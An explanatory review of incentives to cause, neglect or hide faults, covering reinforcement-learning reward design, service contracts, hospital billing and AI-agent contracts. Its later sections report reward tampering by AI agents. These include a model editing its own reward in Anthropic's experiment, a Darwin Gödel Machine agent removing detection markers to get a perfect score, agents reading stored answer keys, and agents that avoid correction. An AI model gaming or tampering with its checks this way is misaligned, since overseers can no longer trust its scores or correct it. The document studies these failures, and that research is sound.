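| Wrong, right | 0 | 11 |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −10 |

If training treated the two attempts as one performance and added up the rewards, a mistake followed by a correction would earn 11, while two right answers would earn 2. More generally, suppose training credits the first attempt with the later reward, discounted by γ. Its total is then

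r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

If the model can get the second answer right whether or not the first is right, only the r₁ term differs, and a right first answer lowers the total reward whenever γα is greater than 1. With α at 10 and γ at 0.8, two right answers receive 1.8, while a deliberate mistake followed by a right answer receives 8.8. A mistake could also make the second answer less likely to be right, but at these values it would still raise the expected reward unless that chance fell by about 80 percentage points or more.

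Kumar and colleagues credit each attempt only with its immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. The first attempt then gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever happens next, so the model gains nothing from a deliberate mistake. They do not present this choice as a safeguard against deliberate mistakes. They report one variant that also credits later reward, with γ at 0.8 and α at 1. The product of γ and α is below 1, so this run did not test whether a model would learn to fail on purpose when doing so increases its total reward.

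SCoRe's bonus resembles half of a potential-based reward. A complete version would also credit the first attempt for reaching a right answer, which would cancel the later deduction for that right answer. SCoRe omits this credit.

SCoRe also protects the first attempt by training in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward for being right, and a strong penalty on the first attempt keeps the model's probabilities for its first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore has to learn to improve on its usual answers, including its usual mistakes. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, the bonus applies, and the penalty is weaker.

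On 500 competition mathematics problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6 per cent right on its first attempt and 41.4 per cent after revising. After training with SCoRe, it got 60.0 per cent right at first and 64.4 per cent after revising. Revision went from losing 11.2 points to gaining 4.4 mostly because the trained model spoiled only about 2 per cent of its right answers, compared with 30 per cent for the original. The share of wrong answers it fixed also rose, from about 10 to 14.5 per cent. A model trained without the bonus got 62.6 per cent right after revising, so the bonus accounted for nine more correct answers out of 500.

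In programming the gain came more from repairs. Before training, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 53.7 to 56.7 per cent between attempts. After training, it improved from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent. A model that had learned to make deliberate mistakes might also have a slightly lower first score, but the difference here is two problems out of 164. In mathematics the first attempts became more accurate. The paper reports no case of a model making a first mistake on purpose.

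Kumar and colleagues instead observed nearly the opposite failure. When they trained the second attempt with ordinary reinforcement learning, both attempts became more accurate but the gap between them did not grow. The model learned to give its best answer at once and then mostly repeat it. This earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes, and may be easier to learn. The variant that credited later reward had the same result. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on pairs of answers in which the second was always right and the first was sometimes right too. On the test problems, none of its revisions fixed a wrong answer or spoiled a right one.

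### One model that plants bugs and fixes them

Deliberate damage can be useful in training, since a model needs faults to practise on. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one language model with 32 billion parameters plant bugs in real software projects and repair them, with different instructions for each role. The model worked in isolated copies, so the damage affected no users.

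As the injector, the model explores a project, finds out how to run its tests, and writes a change that breaks the code. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. As the solver, it receives the broken project and the removed tests, which specify what the code should do, and tries to fix the bug. The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 if any fails.

The injector's reward depends on s, the share of solver attempts that succeed, usually out of eight. It earns

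- −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks,
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The injector earns 0.775 for a bug that one of eight attempts repairs, and −0.575 for a bug that seven of them repair. It gains from hard bugs but loses on impossible ones. Because eight attempts measure difficulty only roughly, it also has to avoid bugs that are only barely solvable. If the solver has a 5 per cent chance of fixing a bug, all eight attempts fail about two times in three, and the injector's expected reward is −0.28. At a 20 per cent chance, the expected reward is 0.34, close to the highest possible expected reward.

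This design avoids the break-and-repair incentive only because the injector does not share in the solver's reward. If the injector received the combined reward of both roles, a trivial bug that all eight attempts repaired would yield 8 − 0.8 = 7.2, while a hard bug that one attempt repaired would yield −6 + 0.775, or about −5.2. The model would then get the most reward by planting trivial bugs and fixing them.

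Automatic checks exclude many worthless bugs before the solver sees them. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and a minimum number must fail once the bug is in place. The bug must also change a minimum number of files. To confirm that each change matters, software restores one changed file at a time and checks that at least one failing test then passes. The solver cannot succeed by editing the tests, because software restores the original test files before grading. It cannot look up the correct code in the project's history either, since Wei and colleagues delete the history.

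Training raised the share of problems the model solved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems from SWE-bench, and by 7.8 points on the 731 harder problems of SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a copy trained on fault descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Wei and colleagues put the noise in such comparisons at around 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the improvement over the model before training is clear, but a small lead over the other copy would be less certain.

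Both roles contributed to the gain. A model trained only to plant bugs got worse at solving problems, and one trained only to repair bugs from earlier runs improved less than the model that did both. But the reward for well-judged difficulty made almost no difference, since results were nearly as good when Wei and colleagues rewarded the injector with 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 otherwise. They suggest that a single noisy number gives the injector too little information to learn what makes a bug hard. The instructions had a clearer effect. When asked only for a bug, the injector often changed a single line, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove whole sections of code or undo past improvements produced better practice material.

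An injector that learned to maximise its reward could make the training useless. Wei and colleagues describe a test that ignores the code and passes at random with a set probability. If that probability were 20 per cent, the injector would earn nearly its highest expected reward forever and the solver would learn nothing. Requiring predictable tests would not prevent this, because a test could base its result on the exact text of the solver's code, which differs between attempts. If the tests were fixed, the injector could put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the code so that the solver could not find it.

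The injector could also keep to one narrow kind of problem and adjust the difficulty, for example by setting longer multiplications as the solver improved. These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report that their model used them. They recommend basing the bugs on many real projects and keeping the injector close to its original instructions. These measures leave the reward's exploitable flaws in place and are meant to end training before the model finds them.

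### Penalties that make an agent undo its work

A principal might instead try to deter damage by penalising any change the agent makes to its surroundings beyond its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found that some penalties of this kind lead an agent to do something good and then reverse it. They subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

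r − βd

Here d measures how far the current state is from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A natural baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.

In one test, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The baseline is what would have happened without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt, it keeps the 50 and the penalties end once the vase breaks. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts it back, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Without any penalty, their agent almost always left the vase safe.

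Offsetting reverses the order of the break-and-repair loop but has a similar cause, since the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase whatever happens to it afterwards. If the agent were instead rewarded for every step at which the vase is safe, it would have a reason to leave the vase off the belt, provided the reward was larger than the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues changed the baseline instead. Comparing the world with its starting state prevented offsetting but caused a different problem in a restaurant where a person was about to eat a dish of sushi from the belt. With two of the three measures of deviation, the agent took the sushi away because the person eating it would have changed the world irreversibly. A better baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at only the latest step. The agent is then penalized for each change only once, when it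 makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. To catch delayed damage, such as the damage from putting a vase on the belt, the method also simulates what would happen next if the agent stopped acting.

With this stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase safe under every measure of deviation tested. The experiments used very small grid worlds and a perfect simulator. Doing nothing is also not always a sensible comparison. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the penalty would not count any lesser damage that the crash would have caused anyway.

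Such penalties would not necessarily stop an agent from breaking a machine to fix it. One of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested counts how many states the agent can no longer reach. Its undiscounted form counts no loss when the agent breaks a machine it can repair, so breaking and fixing the machine would still be worth 3.79. The discounted form also counts the time needed to reach a state, so it slightly penalizes breaking the machine. In the two-state example, repairing the machine incurs exactly the same penalty, because the measure counts lost options without regard to which state the principal prefers.

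## Repair contracts between people and firms

The agent with the two-state machine caused faults, but a firm that earns money from faults can just neglect prevention. Neglect is harder to detect than sabotage because some faults would have happened anyway, and the customer can't tell which ones. The customer can, however, choose a contract that changes who bears the cost of a fault.

### What a supplier gains by preventing faults

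In this invented example, a supplier maintains a customer's machine. In each period, the machine has a 10% chance of developing a fault, or 2% if the supplier spends 3 on prevention. A repair costs the supplier 40, and each fault costs the customer 100 in lost business. The customer can't see whether the supplier paid for prevention.

Suppose the customer pays 60 for each repair, so the supplier makes a profit of 20 on it. Without prevention, the supplier earns 0.10 × 20 = 2 per period on average. With prevention, it earns 0.02 × 20 − 3 = −2.6, so it does better by skipping prevention.

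If the customer instead pays a fixed fee of 10 per period that covers all repairs, the supplier earns 10 − 0.10 × 40 = 6 without prevention and 10 − 0.02 × 40 − 3 = 6.2 with it, so prevention is now slightly more profitable. A third contract keeps the fee and also requires the supplier to compensate the customer for the loss of 100.

| Contract | Without prevention | With prevention | Gain from prevention |
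|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per repair | 2 | −2.6 | −4.6 |
| Fixed fee of 10, repairs included | 6 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Fixed fee of 10, repairs and compensation included | −4 | 4.2 | 8.2 |

Prevention costs 3 per period and avoids 0.08 faults, so a supplier that loses L on each fault gains 0.08L − 3 from it. This gain is positive only if L is above 37.5. Under the fixed fee, L is 40 and the supplier gains only 0.2. If prevention cost 3.3, the supplier would skip it, even though prevention would still save the two parties 7.9 in total. With compensation, L is 140 and the supplier gains 8.2 from prevention at a cost of 3, the same amount that prevention saves the two parties together.

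Compensation creates a different problem if only the supplier reports faults. Each reported fault costs the supplier 140, so it will hide a fault, perhaps by resetting a warning light, whenever hiding costs less. If hiding costs 50, the supplier still gains 0.08 × 50 − 3 = 1 from prevention, but it hides the faults that do occur. If hiding costs 30, the supplier would lose 0.6 on prevention, so it neglects the machine as well. Raising the penalty would not help in either case, because the supplier avoids paying it by hiding the faults.

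Paying for repair therefore rewards failure, while penalising failure rewards concealment. To avoid both, the customer needs an external anchor.

### Paying for flying hours

An airline can partly check the work of the firm that repairs its aircraft, because it knows how many hours they fly. Kim, Cohen and Netessine (2007), in *Performance Contracting in After-Sales Service Supply Chains*, describe a move in aerospace and defence from fixed-price and cost-plus contracts towards payment for performance, which private industry calls "power by the hour".

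*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) tested whether performance-based contracts make aircraft engines more reliable, using data from Rolls-Royce, which makes and maintains engines. Under a time-and-materials contract, the airline pays for parts and labour whenever an engine needs them. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays in proportion to flying hours, and Rolls-Royce bears the cost of repairs.

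The main analysis covered 305 engines that needed at least one unplanned removal from the aircraft between 2002 and 2007. Engines under performance contracts flew an average of 6,575 hours between unplanned removals, compared with 6,016 for the others. An ordinary regression adjusting for age, fleet size and other differences reduced the gap to 30 hours, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

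However, the airlines had chosen their contracts. An airline that works its engines hard has more reason to want Rolls-Royce to pay for repairs, so airlines may choose performance contracts for the engines most likely to fail. To correct for this, Guajardo and colleagues first estimated how likely each engine was to have a performance contract, based on the airline's fleet, its region and the age of the engine model. They then used these estimates to adjust the reliability regression for unobserved traits that affect both contract choice and reliability. With the correction, performance contracts added 2,525 flying hours between unplanned removals (95 per cent confidence interval 882 to 4,168). Across several versions of the analysis, the improvement was about 25 to 40 per cent.

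The large effect appears only with the correction, so the finding depends on whether the correction is right. Every factor that predicts the contract in the first step also appears in the reliability regression. The data include no factor that affects an airline's choice of contract but could not also affect reliability, so the correction relies on an assumption about how the unobserved traits are distributed. Only 65 of the engines had time-and-materials contracts, and no engine was followed through a change of contract. The result supports the theory, but less firmly than a trial with randomly assigned contracts would.

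Rolls-Royce also did more planned maintenance under performance contracts, with 0.56 planned removals per engine compared with 0.35. When Guajardo and colleagues left planned maintenance out of the regression, the estimated effect of the contract rose to 2,968 hours, so extra maintenance may explain about a seventh of that effect. They suggest the rest came from better care at each visit, such as replacing parts before they failed. The data don't include repair costs, so they can't be used to tell whether the improvement was worth the cost.

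### Complications and infections in hospitals

Hospitals often treat the problems that their own care has caused. *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (2013) examined how this affects their income. The study covered all 34,256 surgical discharges in 2010 from a non-profit system of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. Of these, 1,820 (5.3 per cent) involved at least one complication.

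The study compared the contribution margin, which is revenue minus the costs that vary with treatment, for patients with and without complications. For privately insured patients, the margin was $39,017 higher with complications ($55,953 versus $16,936). For patients with Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, it was only $1,749 higher. For patients who paid for themselves or had Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, the margin was lower with complications.

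These figures show that many hospitals have little financial reason to prevent complications. They don't show that anyone harms patients deliberately. They also don't establish how much a hospital would lose by preventing a complication, since patients who develop complications may have needed more expensive care from the start. If complications caused the entire overall difference of $8,084 per patient, preventing them in 100 patients would reduce the hospitals' contribution margin by about $808,000. Total margin per patient, which also counts fixed costs, was lower for those with complications, but a hospital can't quickly cut the cost of its buildings and equipment when patients recover sooner.

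Medicare tried to change this incentive in October 2008, when it stopped paying to treat certain infections that patients caught in hospital. It still paid for infections present on admission, which usually means the hospital detected them within 48 hours. The hospital reports which kind each infection is, so it is in the position of the supplier that pays for faults and is the only one to report them.

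Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, looked for signs of false reports in national claims data. Some states already required hospitals to report infections in detail and follow up on them. Hospitals there should provide better care and detect more infections on admission, so they should report fewer infections caught in hospital and more present on admission. The claims contradicted this, which suggests misreporting in the other states. Bastani and colleagues estimated that hospitals had misreported over 10,000 of nearly 60,000 "present on admission" claims a year, or 18.5 per cent, costing Medicare $200 million.

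The estimate assumes that patients in the two groups of states had no unrecorded differences that affect their risk of infection. A review of eighty medical records at the University of Michigan found frequent errors of this kind, while a government review of a few hundred records across the country found very few. Hospitals may also misreport without meaning to, for example if nurses' notes don't make clear to billing staff when an infection began. Bastani and colleagues leave open whether the misreporting is intentional. The effect for Medicare is the same either way, since the hospital avoids the loss that was supposed to make it prevent infections.

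Earlier studies cited by Bastani and colleagues found that the 2008 rule had little effect on true infection rates, possibly because the penalties were too small. In 2014 Medicare added a programme that penalises the worst-performing quarter of hospitals. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, compared infections after two kinds of surgery targeted by the programme with infections after other surgery, before and after it began. The programme had no statistically significant effect, though the data end in September 2015, only a year after the penalties started. Bastani and colleagues warn that higher penalties may make matters worse by increasing the pressure to misreport, and that these penalties fall hardest on hospitals that report accurately.

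### Services the customer cannot judge

An airline can count flying hours, but a car owner often can't tell whether a repair was needed, even after it is done. Economists call such a service a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), contrast credence goods with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which the buyer judges by drinking it.

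An expert can cheat a customer in several ways. Overtreatment means doing more than the problem requires, such as replacing an engine part that only needs cleaning. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem. Overcharging means billing for a more expensive treatment than the expert carried out.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out a standard model of such markets in 2006. Erlei and Meub (2026) use a version of it in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. In their version, a customer has a major or a minor problem with equal probability and gains 10 if the expert solves it. A minor treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only minor problems, while a major treatment costs 6 and solves both. The expert knows which problem the customer has. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

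With no rules, the expert earns most by always doing the minor treatment and charging for the major one. Customers expect this, so competition pushes the price down to 3. The treatment solves the customer's problem half the time, so the customer gains 5 − 3 = 2 on average, and the expert earns 1.

If customers can verify which treatment they received, the expert can't overcharge but still has a reason to recommend whichever treatment earns more. Under the equal-markup condition, the expert earns the same on both treatments and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. For example, the expert might earn 1 on either treatment when the minor one is priced at 3 and the major one at 7. Raising the major treatment's price to 8 would lead the expert to overtreat, while raising the minor treatment's price to 4 would lead the expert to undertreat. The model predicts that experts will choose equal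 markups, because customers who understand the incentive will avoid experts who don't.

Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but can still overcharge. The expert then bills every customer for the major treatment, and competition brings that price down to 5.

| Rule | Price of the major treatment | Customer's average gain | Expert's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 |
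| Customer can verify the treatment | 7, with the minor one at 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Expert must solve the problem | 5 | 5 | 1 |

In theory, either rule alone doubles the total gain from 3 to 6. This assumes that diagnosis is free and perfectly accurate, and that experts choose honestly when both treatments earn them the same. With equal markups, even a small extra gain from one treatment would bias the diagnosis.

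Separating diagnosis from treatment also removes the bias, because a garage that only diagnoses earns nothing by exaggerating the problem, unless the garage doing the repair pays it for referrals. But the customer pays for two visits, and the second garage may have to take the engine apart again. In the market above, honest service is worth 3 more than unregulated service, so separation is worthwhile only if it adds less than 3 to the total cost. The customer must also be able to check that the second garage did the prescribed work, or that garage can still undertreat or overcharge.

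Second opinions have limits too. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models customers who can search for another expert at a cost, and finds that overtreatment and undertreatment can occur in the same market. When more experts are ethical, customers accept recommendations more readily, so the remaining opportunists have more to gain from fraud.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested liability and verifiability in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. They found that liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, while verifiability had at best a minor one. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but the researchers found no gain in efficiency without liability.

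Under verifiability, sellers have to set equal markups, and buyers have to work out from two prices what a seller will do. Liability requires no such reasoning, but someone has to enforce it. An experiment can do this automatically, while in real markets, as Erlei and Meub point out, it is often impossible to prove that an expert was fraudulent or negligent. Liability works best in the laboratory but may therefore be the hardest rule to apply to a doctor or a garage.

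### Contracts for AI agents

Many customers pay for AI by the token, including the tokens an agent uses to fix its own bugs. This resembles a time-and-materials contract. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, argue that this pricing gives AI agents a reason to write needlessly long answers. They support their argument with a mathematical model but don't test whether agents behave this way.

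Economists have begun to design alternatives. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues for paying AI agents by results. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers a customer who can't see which model a provider used but can pay for a closer inspection. If inspection is cheap enough and reveals the model, it eliminates the moral hazard. Larger test sets also reduce what the provider can gain from its hidden choice. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) extends the theory to services without a fixed end, such as monthly subscriptions, where payment can depend on evidence that builds up during use. These contracts aim to influence the provider, which receives the money.

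It is less clear whether a contract also influences the agent. *Teaming Up with AI* assumes that agents maximise payment minus cost, and acknowledges that this partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats responsiveness as something to measure, since a contract creates no incentive unless the agent's policy can act on it.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this in a text game. An agent can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a cost k to uncover a hidden danger that threatens another agent. Uncovering the danger makes the team succeed, and the agent receives a share α of a team reward of 1. It therefore gains by checking only if

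α > 0.35 + k

If k is 0.10, the agent's share must exceed 0.45. Malenfant varied the share and the cost to find the point at which each model began to check more than half the time. That point was close to the predicted share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (an average error of 0.013), Nemotron-3 Ultra (0.024) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.030).

Other models did not follow the formula. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where checking reduced its reward, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In a fuller version of the game, where the other agent was not scripted, the model almost entirely stopped checking once the cost reached 0.15. The experiment shows that some models can follow stated incentives closely, but the rewards were points in a prompt, so the models might respond differently to a commercial contract.

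Erlei and Meub repeated the credence-goods experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both experts and customers. In single-round markets without rules, experts with no particular objective always planned to do the minor treatment and charge for the major one, and customers stayed away. Under liability, every customer entered the market, though these experts still overcharged. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports the same pattern in earlier simulations.

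Verifiability worked poorly because customers looked at price levels and ignored markups. Experts told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9 on average, for equal markups of 3, but no customer approached them. Every customer approached the experts with no stated objective, who charged 4 and 7, prices that make undertreatment more profitable. Over 16 rounds, almost all customers learned to enter the market but failed to discipline dishonest experts. Telling the experts to care about fairness or the total payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment. This suggests that an agent's instructions can matter more than market rules. However, Erlei and Meub tested only one model, with no real customers or money, and a firm that profits from fraud may not choose such instructions.

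*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if people who check an AI system's work are paid only for accuracy, the payments needed to motivate them grow ever larger as the system's errors become rare. Suppose a worker needs $1 to make up for the effort of a careful check, which would catch any error. If the system errs on one item in ten, checking raises the chance of a correct result from 90% to 100%, so the contract must pay at least $10 per correct item to make checking worthwhile. If the system errs on one item in a hundred, the contract must pay at least $100.

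Better repair can also lead developers to do less to prevent mistakes. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) considers agents that can automatically undo their mistakes, for example by cancelling a pending payment. Developers have to decide how sure an agent must be of a user's wishes before it acts without asking. Frequent questions annoy users, so when mistakes are easy to undo, developers may let the agent guess more often. Some of the resulting mistakes cause losses that can't be undone, such as a forfeited deposit on a flat.

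In the contract example, suppose the supplier's cost of a repair falls from 40 to 5 under the fixed fee, but each fault still costs the customer 100. Prevention would then cost the supplier a net 2.6, although it would save the supplier and customer a net 5.4 together. If the cheaper repair also removed the customer's loss, skipping prevention would be the right decision. Cheap recovery is therefore a problem only when it protects the party that chooses the precautions more than it protects everyone else.

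Bhatia and Neuman present this effect as a hypothesis that no one has measured in working multi-agent systems, and note that researchers still dispute whether safety devices such as seatbelts make people more careless. They propose permanently lowering an agent's reputation score each time the system has to undo one of the agent's actions. This would restore a penalty for mistakes, but it would also give an agent that decides when to start a recovery a reason to leave a mistake in place.

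## Agents that change the test instead of fixing the fault

A coding agent that can edit its own tests can hide a fault, much as the supplier in the contract example could by resetting a warning light. Suppose a test fails because the invoice program reads 03/04 as 4 March, and the company tells the agent to get rid of the failure. The agent can correct the line that reads dates, or it can delete the test. No test fails in either case, and deleting the test is less work. If the agent deletes it, even an honest evaluator will report that every remaining test passes, so the agent doesn't have to inflate its own grade.

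### What an agent can interfere with

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) classifies such interference by what the agent changes. A reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. An agent tampers with it by altering the program or its output, such as by changing the date that the invoice test expects.

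Developers often train a reward function on people's feedback, so an agent can also corrupt the function by influencing the people who give that feedback. The invoice agent might persuade the engineer who maintains the tests that the customer file puts the month first. This is feedback tampering, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a form of reward-function tampering because it also leaves the agent with the wrong reward function.

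In input tampering, an agent gives the function misleading information without changing the function. The invoice agent could run an unchanged test on a sample file that contains only dates such as 04/04, which mean the same whether the day or the month comes first.

Everitt and colleagues work out when an agent has a reason to tamper by drawing diagrams with arrows from each action to everything it can affect. An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its actions to its reward. On the intended path, the action changes the world and the new state of the world earns a reward. If the agent can change its reward function, a second path runs from the action through the function to the reward. Without this second path, the agent has no reason to tamper, but the path's existence doesn't prove that it has one, since the influence along it may be zero.

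Their main example is a small grid world where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. With D diamonds and K rocks in the goal, the reward at each step is

aD + bK

The agent's reward function gives diamonds a weight of a and rocks a weight of b. The user wants only diamonds, so a should be 1 and b should be −1, but the function initially rewards rocks instead. Passing the user corrects the function, but the agent can also switch either weight between −1 and 1 itself. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both weights to 1 and collects everything. It then earns 2 per step for one diamond and one rock, which are together worth 0 to the user.

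### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues develop a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, in which the agent judges its plans by the reward function it has when it makes them. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t and Θₜ the reward function at that step. An ordinary agent planning at step k maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

With the remedy, it maximises

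R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Rewriting the function no longer increases the total directly, because the agent still scores the future with the old one.

However, the agent may now resist correction. If the user corrects its reward function, the agent will later pursue something its present function doesn't reward. An agent that anticipates this has a reason to protect its present function, even if that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a variant that plans as if its present function will never change, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing a change.

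| Agent | Best strategy in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Changes the function, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and anticipates changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores future changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

Another approach is to have the agent treat the user's wishes as a fixed fact it must discover, and the user's feedback as evidence of them. Corrupting the feedback would then only leave the agent less informed. But the agent might seek information in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user, and it might ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.

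These results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. For example, they assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly. If other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Judging plans by the current reward function also doesn't prevent input tampering. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its camera images. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over the lens still believes that there is no diamond. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. None of these designs helps if the developer chose a bad reward, since the agent will then pursue the wrong goal without tampering. The analysis is purely theoretical, and Everitt and colleagues leave it to later experiments to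 test whether trained agents behave as it predicts.

### From flattery to reward tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment on whether language models would tamper with their rewards. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one, by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then put it in a situation it had never been trained on, with access to a copy of its own code, where it could edit the part that set its reward.

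The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 per cent) and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to flatter users substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, and adding standard harmlessness training made no significant difference.

The conditions favoured tampering because the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for making plans. Anthropic therefore made no claim about how models in everyday use would behave.

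Even a rate of 0.14 per cent can matter when a system makes many attempts and keeps the ones that score best. If attempts are independent, about 500 of them give an even chance that at least one involves tampering, and that one may well score highest. Later models have also interfered with or bypassed their evaluation without first going through a series of tasks designed to teach cheating.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

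One such case occurred in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-modifying coding agents whose records were later analysed by He. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to use the system to reduce false claims of tool use. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in very long conversations sometimes wrote out a command and its result without running anything. In one example, the model reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, the false log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

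To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's software add special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the call was fake. An agent could earn up to 1 point on each task for avoiding fake calls. Once it made none, it could earn up to another point for using tools whenever it called the model. The final score was the average over three software tasks, so the maximum was 2.

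Over 150 rounds, one agent made real improvements to how it detected and handled false calls, and reached a score of 1.67 out of 2.0, or five of the six points available. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications without solving the problem of false claims. It had removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find.

In Everitt's terms this is input tampering, because the agent left the detector's code intact and changed the record that the detector read. An agent that judged its plans by its current reward function would have had the same reason to do it. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it. But hiding it was not enough, because the agents could still edit the code that wrote the markers.

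The model may not have meant to defeat the detector. Its edit replaced the markers with a differently structured record, and a comment in the code describes this as a change of format. Intent makes little difference to the result, because the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour an agent that broke the detector by accident just as much as one that broke it on purpose.

The score gave no sign of a problem. Sakana AI says the researchers caught it because the system keeps a traceable record of every change, which showed that the agent had removed the markers. The agents could not modify the process that maintained this record. Such a record helps only if someone reads it, which becomes harder as agents make more changes. The researchers do not report how often agents cheated this way, so the case shows only that the failure can occur.

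### Scores that do not hold up

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports similar problems in systems where one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to improve its score. In one test, agents that analysed commercial contracts passed all 47 cases after finding stored copies of the expected answers. When Wahi isolated the agents from these files, they passed 32 cases (68.1 per cent). Across six sets of tests, every run with access to the answers scored 100 per cent, while runs without access scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent.

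These agents hacked the reward without tampering with it, meaning that they changed neither the reward function nor the information it received about their answers. Wahi discovered the hacking through a mistake in the contract tests. The agents had passed a case whose expected answer no honest analysis would produce.

A score can also mislead when no agent cheats. Wahi tuned an LLM judge to rate software on a five-point scale, using 15 directories of code that engineers had already rated. Its ratings exactly matched the engineers' for 12 of these 15 directories (80 per cent), but for only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9 per cent). If the judge still agreed on the original 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41 per cent).

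Some of this drop may come from errors in the model's labels. Engineers rated only the first 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the remaining 39. Where the judge disagreed with the model, either could have been wrong. Wahi's paper is also one author's field report on single runs of private systems, so others cannot reproduce the figures.

In an early version of the system, the model that was supposed to improve the judge deleted the judge's entire scoring guide. The judge's average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because the software replaced the judge's unreadable ratings with a default of 3, which happened to be closer to the human average. The system adopted the change as an improvement, and only a human audit caught it.

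### Metrics that a system revises itself

Despite these risks, there are good reasons to let a system revise its own metric. For many tasks, such as writing a report, no reliable metric exists. A metric can also stop working as the agent changes. *EvoRS* (2026), which studies rewards that evolve during reinforcement learning, notes that a reward may separate good answers from bad ones early in training but not later. It also warns that finding such a failure does not show that a proposed change will improve the reward.

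*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Double Ratchet, a system that revises both an agent's skills and the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for a particular weakness in the agent's work. The system searches for combinations that agree with the known verdicts on ten reference items, and it also uses the consensus among detectors on unlabelled work. The ten items stay fixed, as does a separate set, hidden from the search, that the researchers use to audit the metric.

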